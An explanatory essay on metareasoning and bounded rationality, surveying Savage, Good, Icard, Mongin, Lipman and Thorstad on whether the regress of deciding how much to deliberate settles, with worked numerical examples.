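# How bounded agents account for the cost of their own deliberation: metareasoning and its regress

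## Why counting the cost of thinking raises a regress

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning: deciding which calculations to carry out, by what method, and when to stop and act. Any agent with limited time, energy or money has some use for it, because a decision may not be worth the time spent on it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to build the cost of thinking into the theory of rational choice, and all run into a regress, a series of decisions about how to decide. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which has its own cost, so one can ask whether that decision was worth making, then whether asking was worth it, and so on.

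The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, posed the problem in 1967 as a puzzle about a bet, which Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes at the head of the paper. A person must risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the person could in principle work it out, but the computation might cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computer time needed to find it costs $12. A guess has one chance in ten of being right and is therefore worth $1 on average. Computing the digit first brings in a certain $10 and a bill for $12, a loss of $2. The person should guess. (Computing is in fact a mistake at any price above $9, because it raises the expected winnings only from $1 to $10.)

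Hardly anyone would dispute this advice, yet the standard theory does not give it.

### What the standard theory leaves out

That theory is expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives the example of an act that has a 0.1 probability of an outcome with utility 5 and a 0.9 probability of an outcome with utility 7, so its expected utility is 6.8. Doyle also warns against confusing utility with cost. A conclusion's usefulness depends on what the question was and when the answer arrived, and has little to do with how long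 the conclusion took to derive. To weigh utility against cost, an agent must first put both on the same scale.

In Savage's version of the theory, an agent's probabilities must be consistent with everything that follows logically from what it knows. The digit of π follows logically, so the agent must give the correct digit probability 1 and should bet on it. This doesn't help someone who does not know the digit. The theory does not allow the "one chance in ten" used in the sum above.

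Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, separates two problems here. The first is logical omniscience, or how to describe an agent that knows the premises without knowing what they imply. In Lipman's example, an agent is offered either $100 or an amount that is zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number but doesn't know which amount it implies. Lipman follows a suggestion that the philosopher Ian Hacking made in reply to Savage, and treats the amount as uncertain to the agent even though logic has already fixed it. This restores the one chance in ten. The second problem, which Icard considers more pressing, is how to compare ways of deliberating when each has a cost. Savage had little hope for it, and wrote in 1954 that he suspected formal attempts to treat calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

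### Type I and Type II rationality

The statistician I. J. Good named the two standards Type I and Type II rationality. A digest on the website CogSci Summaries describes Type I rationality as the principle that an agent should always act to maximise its expected utility. This principle ignores the cost of thinking. Good (1971), in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, defines Type II rationality as maximising expected utility "allowing for the cost of theorizing", an idea he traces to his 1962 article on how rational a manager should be. In Savage's bet, the Type I agent names the right digit, whereas the Type II agent guesses.

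Good's definition has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, an observer rates the agent's conduct after deducting the cost of thinking. On the stronger reading, the agent itself has to find the best amount of thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) adopt the stronger reading in *Selecting Computations*, where they take the definition to describe agents that optimally decide what to compute before they act. An objection in the CogSci Summaries digest is that this would require perfect management of deliberation and is still unrealistic.

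Icard argues that the stronger reading cannot hold everywhere, because three claims are inconsistent: an agent can consult the theory in every situation, consulting it is a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends no deliberation at all, as when a driver is heading at top speed for a fork in the road. Icard gives up the first claim. An observer can still say afterwards that the driver was right not to think.

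### The regress in small numbers

In a chess program, simulating a move and the replies to it is object-level reasoning, which works on the problem itself. Deciding which moves to simulate, and when to stop and play, is meta-level reasoning. The part of the agent that makes these decisions is the controller, and the time, tokens or money it uses is the control cost. The regress arises because the controller's work is also computation that the agent could have skipped.

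Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and has no idea which is which. A calculation that costs 2 has a 0.4 chance of identifying the better option. If it fails, the agent still bears the cost and must guess. At an additional cost of 1, the agent can first study the calculation and learn whether it will work.

| What the agent does | Sum | Expected result |
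|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.5 × 10 | 5.0 |
| Calculates at once | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 2 | 5.0 |
| Studies first, and calculates only if that will work | 0.4 × (10 − 2) + 0.6 × 5 − 1 | 5.2 |
| Asks whether the study is worth 1 (price 0.5), then studies | 5.2 − 0.5 | 4.7 |

So the study was worth doing, by a margin of 0.2. It would not have been if the calculation's chance of working were below one third (guessing is then better) or above one half (calculating at once is better). To know that it should do the study, the agent needs a rough estimate of that chance and has to do the arithmetic. If this inquiry costs 0.5, the agent finishes with less than it would have had by guessing. Whether to make the inquiry is a further question, and answering it has a cost too.

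Hacking was not troubled by this. He advised counting the cost of as many levels as one likes and disregarding the cost of the last, because it "gets rounded off". For example, a programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding how to use hours of computer time. Icard agrees about the programmer but asks how anyone knows that the last level's cost is small in general. In the table, a control cost of 0.5 is small beside the 10 at stake but more than twice the 0.2 that the study gained, which suggests that the cost should be compared with the improvement the controller brings.

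Sometimes adjusting how much to think improves decisions enough to outweigh the cost of the adjustment. Icard ran 100,000 simulated decision problems in which agents could draw samples from a model of the world before choosing, at an average cost of 1.5 per sample. The best agents that always drew the same number of samples, two or three, averaged 67.4. An agent that used a five-step table to set the number of samples according to their current cost averaged 68.5, even after the cost of one extra sample was deducted for the lookup. These results leave out the cost of devising the table, which Icard had done in advance.

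### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether the regress stops can mean several things. One is what makes it rational for an agent to stop at one level when it has not examined the level above. Gilbert Ryle raised this in 1949, in a passage that Icard quotes. He argued that if acting intelligently required first reflecting on how to act, then reflecting intelligently would require first reflecting on how to reflect, and nobody could begin. He concluded that people can think appropriately without first considering what is appropriate. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad treats the regress of higher-order decision problems as a problem for theories of rational choice that account for cognitive limits, and reviews proposals to weaken the norms of rationality or to apply them to behaviour only indirectly.

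The regress may instead be a question about whether the recommendation ever stops changing as the agent reasons at higher levels. Even if the agent could go up as many levels as it liked without using time or effort, reasoning one level up might recommend calculating, two levels up guessing, and three levels up calculating again. Lipman's model addresses this question, as does a different one by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser.

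The regress may instead be a question about the total effort that all the levels of deliberation require. If the first level takes 2 units of effort and each level above it takes half as much as the one below, the total 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... never exceeds 4, whereas if every level takes 1 unit, the total grows without limit as levels are added.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The recommendation could settle at the second level while each further check still costs 1, so the total cost grows without limit. The costs could halve each time, which keeps the total finite, while the recommendation never settles. An agent with a fixed rule of "one study, then act" has a definite answer and a finite total cost, but no reason to do one study rather than some other number.

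For a single meta level, Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an optimal policy runs is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain on average by learning the truth outright) divided by the cost of one computation. In the example above, perfect information would raise the result from 5 to 10, so if each computation costs 0.5, the best policy runs at most ten on average. Individual runs can be longer, and Hay and colleagues describe a case in which the optimal policy has a small chance of exceeding any given limit, so its computations can cost more than the decision is worth. The bound also covers only the computations that the policy selects, not the work of finding the policy.

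### Metering, forecasting and optimising

Accounting for the cost of deliberation involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Metering is counting the resources the agent has used so far. Forecasting is predicting the resources that further deliberation will use and the benefit it will bring. Optimising is choosing how much to deliberate.

A program can read a clock or count tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) with very little computation. But knowing how much it has already used is little help in deciding whether to continue, because that depends on how much more it will need. Suppose that the bettor in Savage's puzzle has spent $7 on computing and has no digit yet. If another $5 will produce the digit, it pays to continue, because the digit is worth $9 more than a guess, even though the total bill will then exceed the prize. If it will take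 another $10, it is better to stop and guess.

To tell these cases apart, the agent has to make a forecast, and as Icard points out, this requires beliefs about how its own beliefs will change if it thinks for longer. It could find out by doing the thinking, but it was hoping to avoid that effort. The usual workaround is to sort computations into types by some easily detected feature and learn from experience what each type tends to be worth. These estimates are often inconsistent with one another, but they can still improve performance.

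Optimising remains hard even when the forecasts are good, because the best choice now may depend on what the agent would do after each possible result. The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or cost of each step. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, so the state must contain everything relevant from the past. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Hay and colleagues apply this model to deliberation. Their states are the results the agent has computed so far, and its actions are to run another computation, at a cost, or to stop and take whichever option then looks best. To impose a budget,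 a designer can add the amount already spent to the state, which requires metering that amount.

Icard works through an example based on Hacking's programmer. A scientist must report whether a road will be icy, and the chances are even. A report of ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if wrong; a report of no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if wrong. Reporting ice without any calculation has an expected value of −2.5. An exact calculation costs 2.5 and gives a report that is right nine times in ten, but it has only a 0.4 chance of finishing. A simulation also costs 2.5, always finishes, and is right three times in four. For a price of 1 the scientist can find out beforehand whether the exact calculation will finish. On these figures, attempting the exact calculation at once is worth −0.4 and simulating at once is worth 1.25. Checking first, and then using whichever method is suitable, is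 worth 2.35. (Icard's own totals for the last two are −1.125 and 0.825, owing to slips in the arithmetic, but checking first comes out best either way.)

Deciding how to calculate was worth its cost to the scientist here. The analysis counts the costs of 2.5 and 1, but it leaves out the cost of forecasting the probabilities of 0.4, nine in ten and three in four, listing the methods, and comparing them. Icard similarly objects that programs that select their own computations usually leave out the costs of working out the best strategy and formulating the problem.

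## When the chain of higher-order decisions settles and when it does not

When an analysis leaves out a cost, the natural remedy is to add it. In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter doubted whether anyone could include every cost this way, because an optimisation that covered every consideration, including its own costs, "sounds like it may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference". Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* quotes the remark and writes the regress as a sequence, P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on. P is the original problem, such as how many workers to hire, and each F adds the cost of solving the problem inside its brackets.

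Self-reference does not always lead to contradiction, however. Suppose a restaurant adds a service charge of one tenth of the final bill, including the charge itself. This definition is circular, but if the food costs 90, a bill of 100 satisfies it, with a charge of 10. A cashier could also approach this amount through a regress. Adding a tenth of 90 makes the bill 99, adding a tenth of 99 to the original 90 makes it 99.9, and further corrections bring it as close to 100 as anyone likes. The amount 100 is a fixed point of this calculation, meaning a value that the calculation returns unchanged. If the charge were instead equal to the entire final bill, the corrections would give 90, 180, 270 and so on, and no amount would satisfy the definition. So whether an optimisation can include its own cost may depend on how the costs change from one level to the next.

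Conlisk sees no reason to expect that the sequence of problems will often converge, or that its limit would describe a problem that any decision maker faces. He advises economists to model only P and F(P). This is a matter of convenience, as he more or less admits, because someone who cannot solve P may well be unable to solve F(P), which is often more complicated.

### When an infinite regress is harmless

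Ryle, whose argument against planning before every intelligent act was discussed earlier, thought that showing a theory leads to an infinite regress was enough to refute it. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, objects that this standard would refute every existing theory of rational choice, since they all describe choice as guided by some prior operation. These include Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which the agent takes the first option that is good enough.

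Game theorists also rely on infinite regresses that trouble nobody. They often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge: each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on. No finite number of these statements exhausts the assumption. Yet one can define common knowledge without the endless list. (Roughly, the players are in a situation in which everybody knows the rules and everybody knows that they are all in that situation.)

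Mongin therefore asks whether the sequence converges. On his definition, a regress of decisions is harmless if the principle gives the same recommendation at every level from some point onwards, and vicious otherwise. The restaurant bill would fail this test, because it gets ever closer to 100 without reaching it. Mongin considers a looser test, which would require only that the sequence approach a limit, possible but less plausible for decisions.

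### A firm that pays its programmers

Mongin's model, adapted from a more abstract framework he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, has a finite set of states and a finite set of decisions. A first-level rule assigns a decision to each state. The best such rule, r₁*, picks the decision with the highest utility in every state, with no deduction for the cost of working it out. Level 2 adds a cost function, C₁, which gives the cost of each first-level rule in each state. A second-level rule assigns a first-level rule to each state, and the best one, r₂*, picks the first-level rule with the highest utility after subtracting C₁. The cost of second-level rules, C₂, enters only at level 3. The same holds at every level: "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost."

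His example is a firm deciding how much labour to employ, where the state is the wage. The firm employs programmers to work out the best level of production and pays them the same wage as its workers, so the wage they must respond to also determines what they cost.

Mongin gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the daily wage is either 2 or 4, and the firm can hire 10 workers, who bring in 100 a day, or 20 workers, who bring in 130. At wage 2, the firm earns 130 − 40 = 90 with 20 workers and 100 − 20 = 80 with 10. At wage 4, it earns 130 − 80 = 50 with 20 workers and 100 − 40 = 60 with 10. The best first-level rule is therefore "hire 20 at wage 2 and 10 at wage 4". Now suppose that a rule with a single output, such as "always hire 20", takes one programmer-day, and a rule with two different outputs takes three.

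| First-level rule | Programmer-days | Profit at wage 2 | Profit at wage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 20 at wage 2, 10 at wage 4 | 3 | 90 − 6 = 84 | 60 − 12 = 48 |
| Always hire 20 | 1 | 90 − 2 = 88 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Always hire 10 | 1 | 80 − 2 = 78 | 60 − 4 = 56 |
| Hire 10 at wage 2, 20 at wage 4 | 3 | 80 − 6 = 74 | 50 − 12 = 38 |

Once the firm counts the cost of its programmers, its best rule at level 1 is no longer best at either wage. At level 2, the best choice is "always hire 20" when the wage is 2 and "always hire 10" when it is 4. But this choice is a rule with two outputs, and at level 3 the firm must count the cost of programming it. If second-level rules take as many programmer-days as first-level ones, the level 2 rule earns 88 − 6 = 82 at wage 2. A single-output rule, "install 'always hire 20' whatever the wage", earns 86. The level 2 rule is therefore not the best at level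 3, and for the same reason the level 3 rule will not be the best at level 4.

The general proof assumes that a rule costs more the more distinct outputs it has, and that rules with equally many outputs cost the same. Suppose r₁* gives different decisions in at least two states. In any given state, no rule can do better before costs than r₁*, because r₁* already picks the best decision there. The constant rule that always gives this decision does just as well in that state and costs less, so level 2 replaces r₁* with it. Since r₁* gives different decisions in different states, level 2 uses different constant rules in different states, so r₂* is not constant either. The same argument applies to r₂* and to every rule above it, so the sequence does not settle in any state. If r₁* is constant, no cheaper rule exists and every level keeps it. In the example, r₁* would be constant if the two possible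 wages were 2 and 2.5, since the large crew would then be best at both.

This result arises because the firm observes the wage at every level. It already knows the wage when it chooses a first-level rule, so a rule that checks the wage again wastes programmers. The firm must still match the crew to the wage, but it now does so at a higher level, whose cost it has not yet counted.

### What the result depends on

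In this example, the firm hires 20 workers at wage 2 and 10 at wage 4 at every level. The rule behind this decision keeps changing, but a test based only on crew sizes would show that the regress had settled at once. The firm's profits fall if it actually pays for each level, since each one costs at least 2 a day at the lower wage.

The assumption of equal costs also matters. Mongin covers it with the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), but it may not hold. Suppose that planning for a crew of 20 takes seven programmer-days, planning for 10 takes one, and any rule with two outputs takes nine, so that rules with more outputs still cost more. At wage 2, "always hire 20" now brings in 90 − 14 = 76 and "always hire 10" brings in 78. At wage 4, "always hire 10" is also best, with 56. The level 2 recommendation is therefore the same at both wages, and it stays the same at all later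 levels as long as single-output rules cost the same as one another there. The cost of thinking leads the firm to hire 10 workers at wage 2 instead of 20, and the regress settles although r₁* was not constant.

Mongin himself points out another special feature of the model, that one variable, the wage, influences every level. This fits a firm in which the same programmers do the calculations at each level, or one with a separate grade of programmer for each level, provided the grades' wages rise and fall together. He writes that the regress would change completely in character if the variable did not influence all the costs at once.

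He does not work out such a case, but the chain settles immediately in one variation. Suppose programmers earn a fixed wage of 1, and the firm installs its hiring rule before it learns the workers' wage, which is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The two-output rule then averages 75 before costs and 72 after them, while either constant rule averages 70 before costs and 69 after. The two-output rule is therefore the best choice at level 2, as it was at level 1. Since that choice does not vary with anything, there is no cheaper way to reach it at level 3. A rule that responds to the wage is worth paying for here because the firm chooses the rule before it learns the wage.

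The non-convergence result is much narrower than a proof that thinking about thinking never settles. Mongin says that other assumptions, equally easy to state, would prevent convergence in at least some states. But he presents his overall case as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and the argument works only if the burden of proof lies with those who defend optimisation.

### Reflective coherence

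The argument depends on what Mongin calls reflective coherence. An agent can apply a decision principle to the circumstances alone, or to the circumstances together with how it applied the principle to them. A use of the principle is reflectively coherent if both give the same conclusion. Optimisation fails this test in the original firm example, because the firm uses the two-output rule to optimise its hiring, but by the standard of optimisation it should not use that rule. Mongin reads Winter's 1975 remark as more about this coherence than about the regress. He compares reflective coherence to a requirement in ethics that the means should not undermine the end, as they would if someone tried to impose tolerance by killing the intolerant.

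Economists and philosophers who discussed the argument with Mongin tended to resist it in one of three ways. Some said that reflective coherence has no place in assessing a decision principle. Mongin grants that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, which he thinks may explain Simon's silence about the regress. But he is asking whether it is rational to optimise, and if a principle implies that it should not be used, that seems a good reason to give it up, at least in those circumstances.

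Others replied that people reason only to a finite number of levels, so nobody can tell whether the regress converges. Mongin answers that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite time if each were short enough. That doesn't help the firm, for which every level takes at least one programmer-day. His better answer is that the objection leaves the economist who makes it with a problem either way. If agents optimise only up to level 3, the economist's theory is not really a theory of optimisation. If they optimise at higher levels without being aware of it, the theory requires well-defined costs at those levels, so the theorist still faces the regress.

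The remaining objection was that every decision principle leads to a regress, so the argument cannot count against optimisation in particular. Mongin agrees that they all lead to one but denies that they all diverge. For example, the recommendations of the routine "optimise up to level 3, and above that always keep the rule from the level below" stop changing because the routine stipulates that they should. Mongin admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient, and the convergence test gives no reason to choose level 3 over level 2 or level 5. Lin (2014) takes up the separate question of what makes it rational to stop at a finite level. One can also judge the routine from outside by its total results, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

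### Lipman's search for a complete list of options

Lipman starts from a similar worry, that an agent unable to find the best action may be just as unable to find the best procedure for choosing one. He models the agent's limits as limits in how it perceives its situation. Those perceptions can be badly wrong, but Lipman argues that a modeller has to assume the agent does whatever looks best to it given them. The difficulty is describing the perceptions completely.

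The agent in his earlier example can take $100 or an amount that depends on a 500-digit number. Its third option is to try to compute the amount, say with a calculator, but it may not know whether the calculator can handle the number or how long the job would take. It could try to find out by buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language, but it may be unsure about those options too. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which may bring new options for resolving it.

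According to Lipman, the regress stops if there is a set of options and a set of uncertainties such that the uncertainties include everything the agent doubts about the options, and the options include every way the agent has of resolving the uncertainties. This is a fixed point like the restaurant bill, except that a list of options stays the same. A solution exists trivially if the agent has no uncertainty or no way of reducing it. Lipman asks whether one exists without either assumption.

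He builds the list level by level. Level 0 contains the actions and the agent's uncertainty about them, which he represents as a set of states the agent thinks possible. A computation reveals something about which state is the true one. A decision procedure specifies which action to take or which computation to run first, and what to do after each possible output. Level 1 contains all the procedures the agent can build from computations about its level 0 uncertainty, along with its new doubts about those procedures, such as what they cost. Level 2 contains all the procedures that can also include computations about the level 1 doubts, and so on. Every option stays on the list, and adding procedures does not change how the agent sees the options already there.

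#### Why one level for each whole number may not be enough

Suppose the modeller lists every procedure that appears at level 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list is still incomplete. It omits, for example, a procedure that first investigates something at level 0, then something at level 1, then something at level 2, and never stops. This procedure does not appear at any finite level, because each level allows questions only about the levels below it. Yet the agent could in principle carry it out once the model includes all the uncertainties. Similarly, a list of all decimals of finite length includes 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on, but does not contain one third.

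A procedure can cause this problem even if it always stops. Lipman describes one that never takes more than two steps. Its first computation has infinitely many possible outputs, such as the whole numbers. If the output is 17, the procedure next investigates something at level 17, so no finite level covers all the possible runs.

The ordinary sequence is complete if each computation has finitely many possible outputs, there is a limit on the number of steps in a procedure, and one computation can reveal information about only finitely many levels. Lipman accepts a limit on steps when the agent has a deadline and every computation takes some minimum time, but he prefers not to assume one in general because there is typically time for one more computation. For an agent with a fixed budget of time or tokens, though, the restrictions seem natural enough, and the longer sequences that follow would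 be unnecessary.

#### Why one computation must not reveal too much

No sequence, however long, reaches a fixed point if any question about the states counts as a possible computation. For every group of states, there would then be a computation that determines whether the true state belongs to that group. A set always has more groups than members. Three states form eight groups (counting the empty group and the group of all three), eight states form 256, and Georg Cantor proved that the same holds for infinite sets. There would therefore always be more computations than states, so the states could not capture everything the agent might be unsure of about the computations. Adding states to make up the difference would create still more computations.

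Lipman therefore limits how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The limit can be a very large infinite number, so he does not consider it very restrictive, but it must stay fixed as the list grows.

#### Counting past the whole numbers

With this limit in place, Lipman continues the sequence beyond all the finite levels, which makes it transfinite. Level ω comes after levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and collects everything in them. Level ω + 1 adds the procedures that can investigate all of those uncertainties together, including the procedure that works up through every finite level. The sequence continues with ω + 2 and so on, and eventually reaches another level that collects everything before it.

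The sequence stops producing new procedures because there is a fixed limit on how many ways each procedure can branch. If a computation has k possible outputs, a procedure can lead to at most k different histories after one computation, k² after two, and so on. The total, 1 + k + k² + ..., may be infinite, but it does not depend on how far up the sequence the procedure appears. The modeller can therefore choose a level so high that the computations any one procedure uses all lie below some earlier level. Any procedure that seems to become available at the high level was already available at an earlier one.

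In the ordinary case, computations produce finite strings of characters, so a procedure has at most as many histories as there are whole numbers. Suppose the limit on a single computation is no larger than this. Level ω is then too low, because the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on lead up to it. The first level with uncountably many levels below it is high enough, because no sequence of lower levels with one step for each whole number leads up to it.

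In Lipman's account, the modeller goes through the levels to prove that a complete list exists. It would be absurd to suppose that the agent does this too. The agent already has the list, with some impression of how good each option is, and picks the one that looks best. In this sense Lipman considers it legitimate to assume that a limited agent chooses an "optimal" procedure. The result is nonconstructive, which means it proves that a suitable list exists without showing how to write one down. The agent also still has some doubts, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

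### Why the two results are compatible

Lipman came across Mongin and Walliser's 1988 paper only after finishing his own, and remarked that its approach and conclusions were quite different. The regress fails to settle in one model and always settles in the other, but the models differ in their assumptions and in what is being tested.

| | Mongin | Lipman |
|---|---|---|
| What each level does | Replaces the rule chosen one level below | Adds options and keeps the earlier ones |
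| What has to stop changing | The recommended rule | The list of options and uncertainties |
| How the agent ranks its options | By utility minus the costs counted so far | By how good they look to the agent, expected costs included |
| Main restriction | Rules with more distinct outputs cost more, and one variable influences every level | A single computation can draw on only so many levels of uncertainty |
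| Length of the sequence | One level for each whole number | As long as necessary |

A list of options can be complete even if a rule for choosing among them would keep changing its recommendation. Lipman's approach would put all the firm's options on one list: "always hire 20", the two-output rule, and every arrangement in which programmers choose rules for other programmers. At wage 2, "always hire 20" brings in 88, while using another level of programmers to select that rule brings in 86. A firm that sees these values correctly will choose the 88 and employ no further level. A firm that misjudges them may choose a different option, but it will still choose one. In Mongin's model the firm never makes this comparison, because the programmers at each level choose only the rule for the level below, not whether to add another level.

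A real firm would have to spend resources on the comparison. Lipman's procedures include the costs of the computations inside them, but his agent forms an impression of each option and sees which looks best at no cost. If these steps were costly, one could ask again whether the comparison was worth making. Lipman avoids this question by treating the impressions as gut feelings that the agent has before it computes anything. Whether that is reasonable probably depends on the agent. A person may well have a rough feeling about whether to use a calculator, but is unlikely to have one about every procedure on a list that took a transfinite sequence to construct.

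Lipman acknowledges that he takes the agent's perceptions as given and does not explain how they arise from the facts. He suspects that small details of presentation matter. An agent looking at a table of 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the one in the next row, but may well miss this if the better one is in row 20,000. Mongin's model of the firm has a similar gap, since it includes the cost of calculating but not the cost of formulating the problem. A firm that counted the latter would also have to pay to find out what its cost functions are.

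## What could make it rational to stop deliberating

A fixed rule such as "optimise up to level 3" ends deliberation, but that alone doesn't make stopping rational, since running out of time or falling asleep would end it too.

Consider a doctor who has two minutes to choose between two treatments, A and B, for a patient who is getting worse. At first she thinks A has a 70% chance of working and B a 60% chance. B's chance is 30% if the patient takes a certain heart medicine and 90% if the patient doesn't. For now, she thinks these two cases are equally likely. She read the patient's list of medicines that morning and would remember the answer if she thought for a minute, but each minute of delay lowers either treatment's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

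| What the doctor does | Patient does not take the medicine | Patient takes the medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A at once | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gives B at once | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Thinks for a minute, then gives the better treatment | 75% | 55% | 65% |

She gives A at once, which is best on average by 5 points. But the medicine is not on the list, so what she read that morning favours B. If she had spent half a minute asking whether to think and then given A, the chance of success would have been 62.5%, lower than if she had simply started thinking.

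### Good deliberation that leads to a bad act

Thorstad points out that as the regress adds levels, the description of the doctor's decision soon stops resembling any problem that real people face, even though each level seems to make it more complete. Thorstad wants a solution to identify the problem the agent really faces, show that this problem normally has a rational answer, and explain how an agent with limited powers could face it.

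He pairs the regress with a puzzle he calls rational irrationality, in which sensible deliberation leads to an act that looks irrational. His example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is often a good way to choose a room. But the traveller may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and then book a barely adequate one at the top of the price range. The traveller would probably switch to the $100 room after seeing the two side by side.

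The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" where deliberation costs more than it is worth. Thorstad wants to avoid this conclusion and explain why it is tempting. The doctor's case raises the same puzzle, because she was right not to spend a minute thinking, but she gave the treatment that her own knowledge counted against.

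### Judging the act by the deliberation behind it

One way to remove the conflict is to count an act as rational if the process that produced it was rational. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection and describes it as the orthodox view among theorists of bounded rationality. Herbert Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If acting at once was an appropriate way for the doctor to decide, then giving A was rational too. Some theorists extend the idea to the regress. They look for the best option in a problem that includes every level of deliberation, such as the one Lipman constructs, and count whatever follows from that option as rational.

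Thorstad's main objection is that indirection forces the same verdict on the act, the deliberation and the metacognition (the agent's monitoring and control of its own thinking). He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Several measures suggest that these people are aware they might be wrong, so their monitoring seems to work. Their control may be reasonable too. Someone who overrode every quick answer would avoid this mistake but put a lot of effort into checking answers that were already right, so sensible control lets some errors through. The natural verdict is that people reason badly about the bat and ball although they manage their reasoning well. A defender of indirection can't say this, and has to call the answer of 10 cents rational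 if good metacognition led to it.

Indirection protects the doctor from the charge of carelessness, but it implies that there was nothing wrong with giving A, even though she would probably have taken back the choice as soon as she remembered the list. It also doesn't explain why acting at once was appropriate. If the answer is that a good way of deciding how to decide would have recommended it, the same question arises about using that way of deciding.

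### Lowering the standard

Another response is to ask less of a rational agent. Finding the best vinegar on a shelf might take half an hour, and it seems excessive to call any other purchase irrational. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote discussed the view that an act is right if it is good enough. Jon Elster had applied a similar idea to the regress in 1983, arguing that the agent should stop deliberating at some level and can do so rationally by settling for a satisfactory choice.

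*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the question of when an agent has thought enough "Hamlet's problem". It proposes ending the regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level or, in the version it prefers, by questioning what "optimal" means when an agent can always extend the analysis. It treats the problem of relevance similarly. An agent that had to examine every irrelevant fact before ignoring it would never finish. But a doctor does not have to decide to ignore the colour of a patient's shoes, because most irrelevant facts never enter the analysis.

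Thorstad thinks weaker standards would count too many choices as rational. Slote imagines a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no delay or risk. She seems to have no good reason to turn down the extra money, which she could give to charity. Weaker standards also fit badly with how people react to their mistakes. A traveller who has booked the wrong room may defend the way they chose it, but will not usually insist that the booking itself was rational and should stand.

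Thorstad's most serious example is a mother who borrows too much because work and urgent bills take up all her attention. The family is evicted when she cannot repay the loan. Thorstad argues that her pattern of attention was rational, but that her family can blame her for taking the loan, so taking it must have been irrational. This inference is open to doubt, since people can blame someone for a choice without thinking it irrational.

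An agent that acts without further thought has no guarantee that the result will be satisfactory. But searching for a satisfactory option requires deciding what counts as satisfactory, which options to examine first, and when to change the requirements. People often deliberate about these decisions too, so the regress can recur.

If the doctor counts any plan with at least a 60% chance of success as satisfactory, all three plans in the table pass. She may stop, but she may equally well think for a minute or give B at once. If she requires 75%, none of them passes. Requiring only a satisfactory plan avoids the objection that a rational agent would have to prove its stopping point optimal, but it gives no reason for choosing one threshold over another.

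### Separate verdicts for separate levels

Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, is to judge acts and ways of deciding directly, counting each as rational if no alternative of its kind has a higher expected utility. The verdicts can differ because the cost of thinking affects the value of a way of deciding but not the value of the act. If the doctor's expected utilities reflect everything she knows, giving A was irrational, because B had a 90% chance of success. Deciding at once was still rational, because its average chance of success was 70%, compared with 65% for thinking first.

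Knight's paradox then disappears, because no act is both rational and irrational. Thorstad thinks people fall into the paradox because philosophers have paid so much attention to acts. Someone who wants to say that a person deliberated well is tempted to defend the resulting act too. In most contexts, Thorstad thinks, the quality of the deliberation deserves at least as much attention. Whether we assess the act or the deliberation can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose someone believes that homelessness is unjust unless it results from a person's own irrational choice. If "irrational choice" means the irrational act of taking the loan, the mother's eviction was no injustice, but if it means irrational deliberation, she has been treated unfairly unless someone houses her.

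Level separation implies that the regress is a series of separate problems for the doctor, each with its own answer, and that she need not solve them all at once. She probably faces only the first few, since people can't respond as rational agents to considerations at very high levels, though Thorstad allows that some Bayesians may disagree. At the twelfth level, the rational course may be to do nothing. At the lower levels, she doesn't need an elaborate theory of her own mind, because people seem to control their thinking largely through feelings that arise from the experience of deliberating.

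This explains how stopping could be rational without an endless series of decisions. It is less helpful to an agent deciding whether to stop. Whether the doctor was rational to stop depends on how 70% compares with 65%. She never made that comparison, and making it would have taken some of the time she was trying to save.

### Probabilities that change through thought

Whether giving A was irrational also depends on which probabilities count. If they must reflect everything that follows from what the doctor knows, as in Savage's theory, B's probability was 90% all along. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967 as a reply to Savage, Hacking (2012) instead allows an agent's probabilities to change through thought alone. The doctor's probability for B can then rise from 60% to 90% when she recalls the list, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.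 I. J. Good called such probabilities dynamic.

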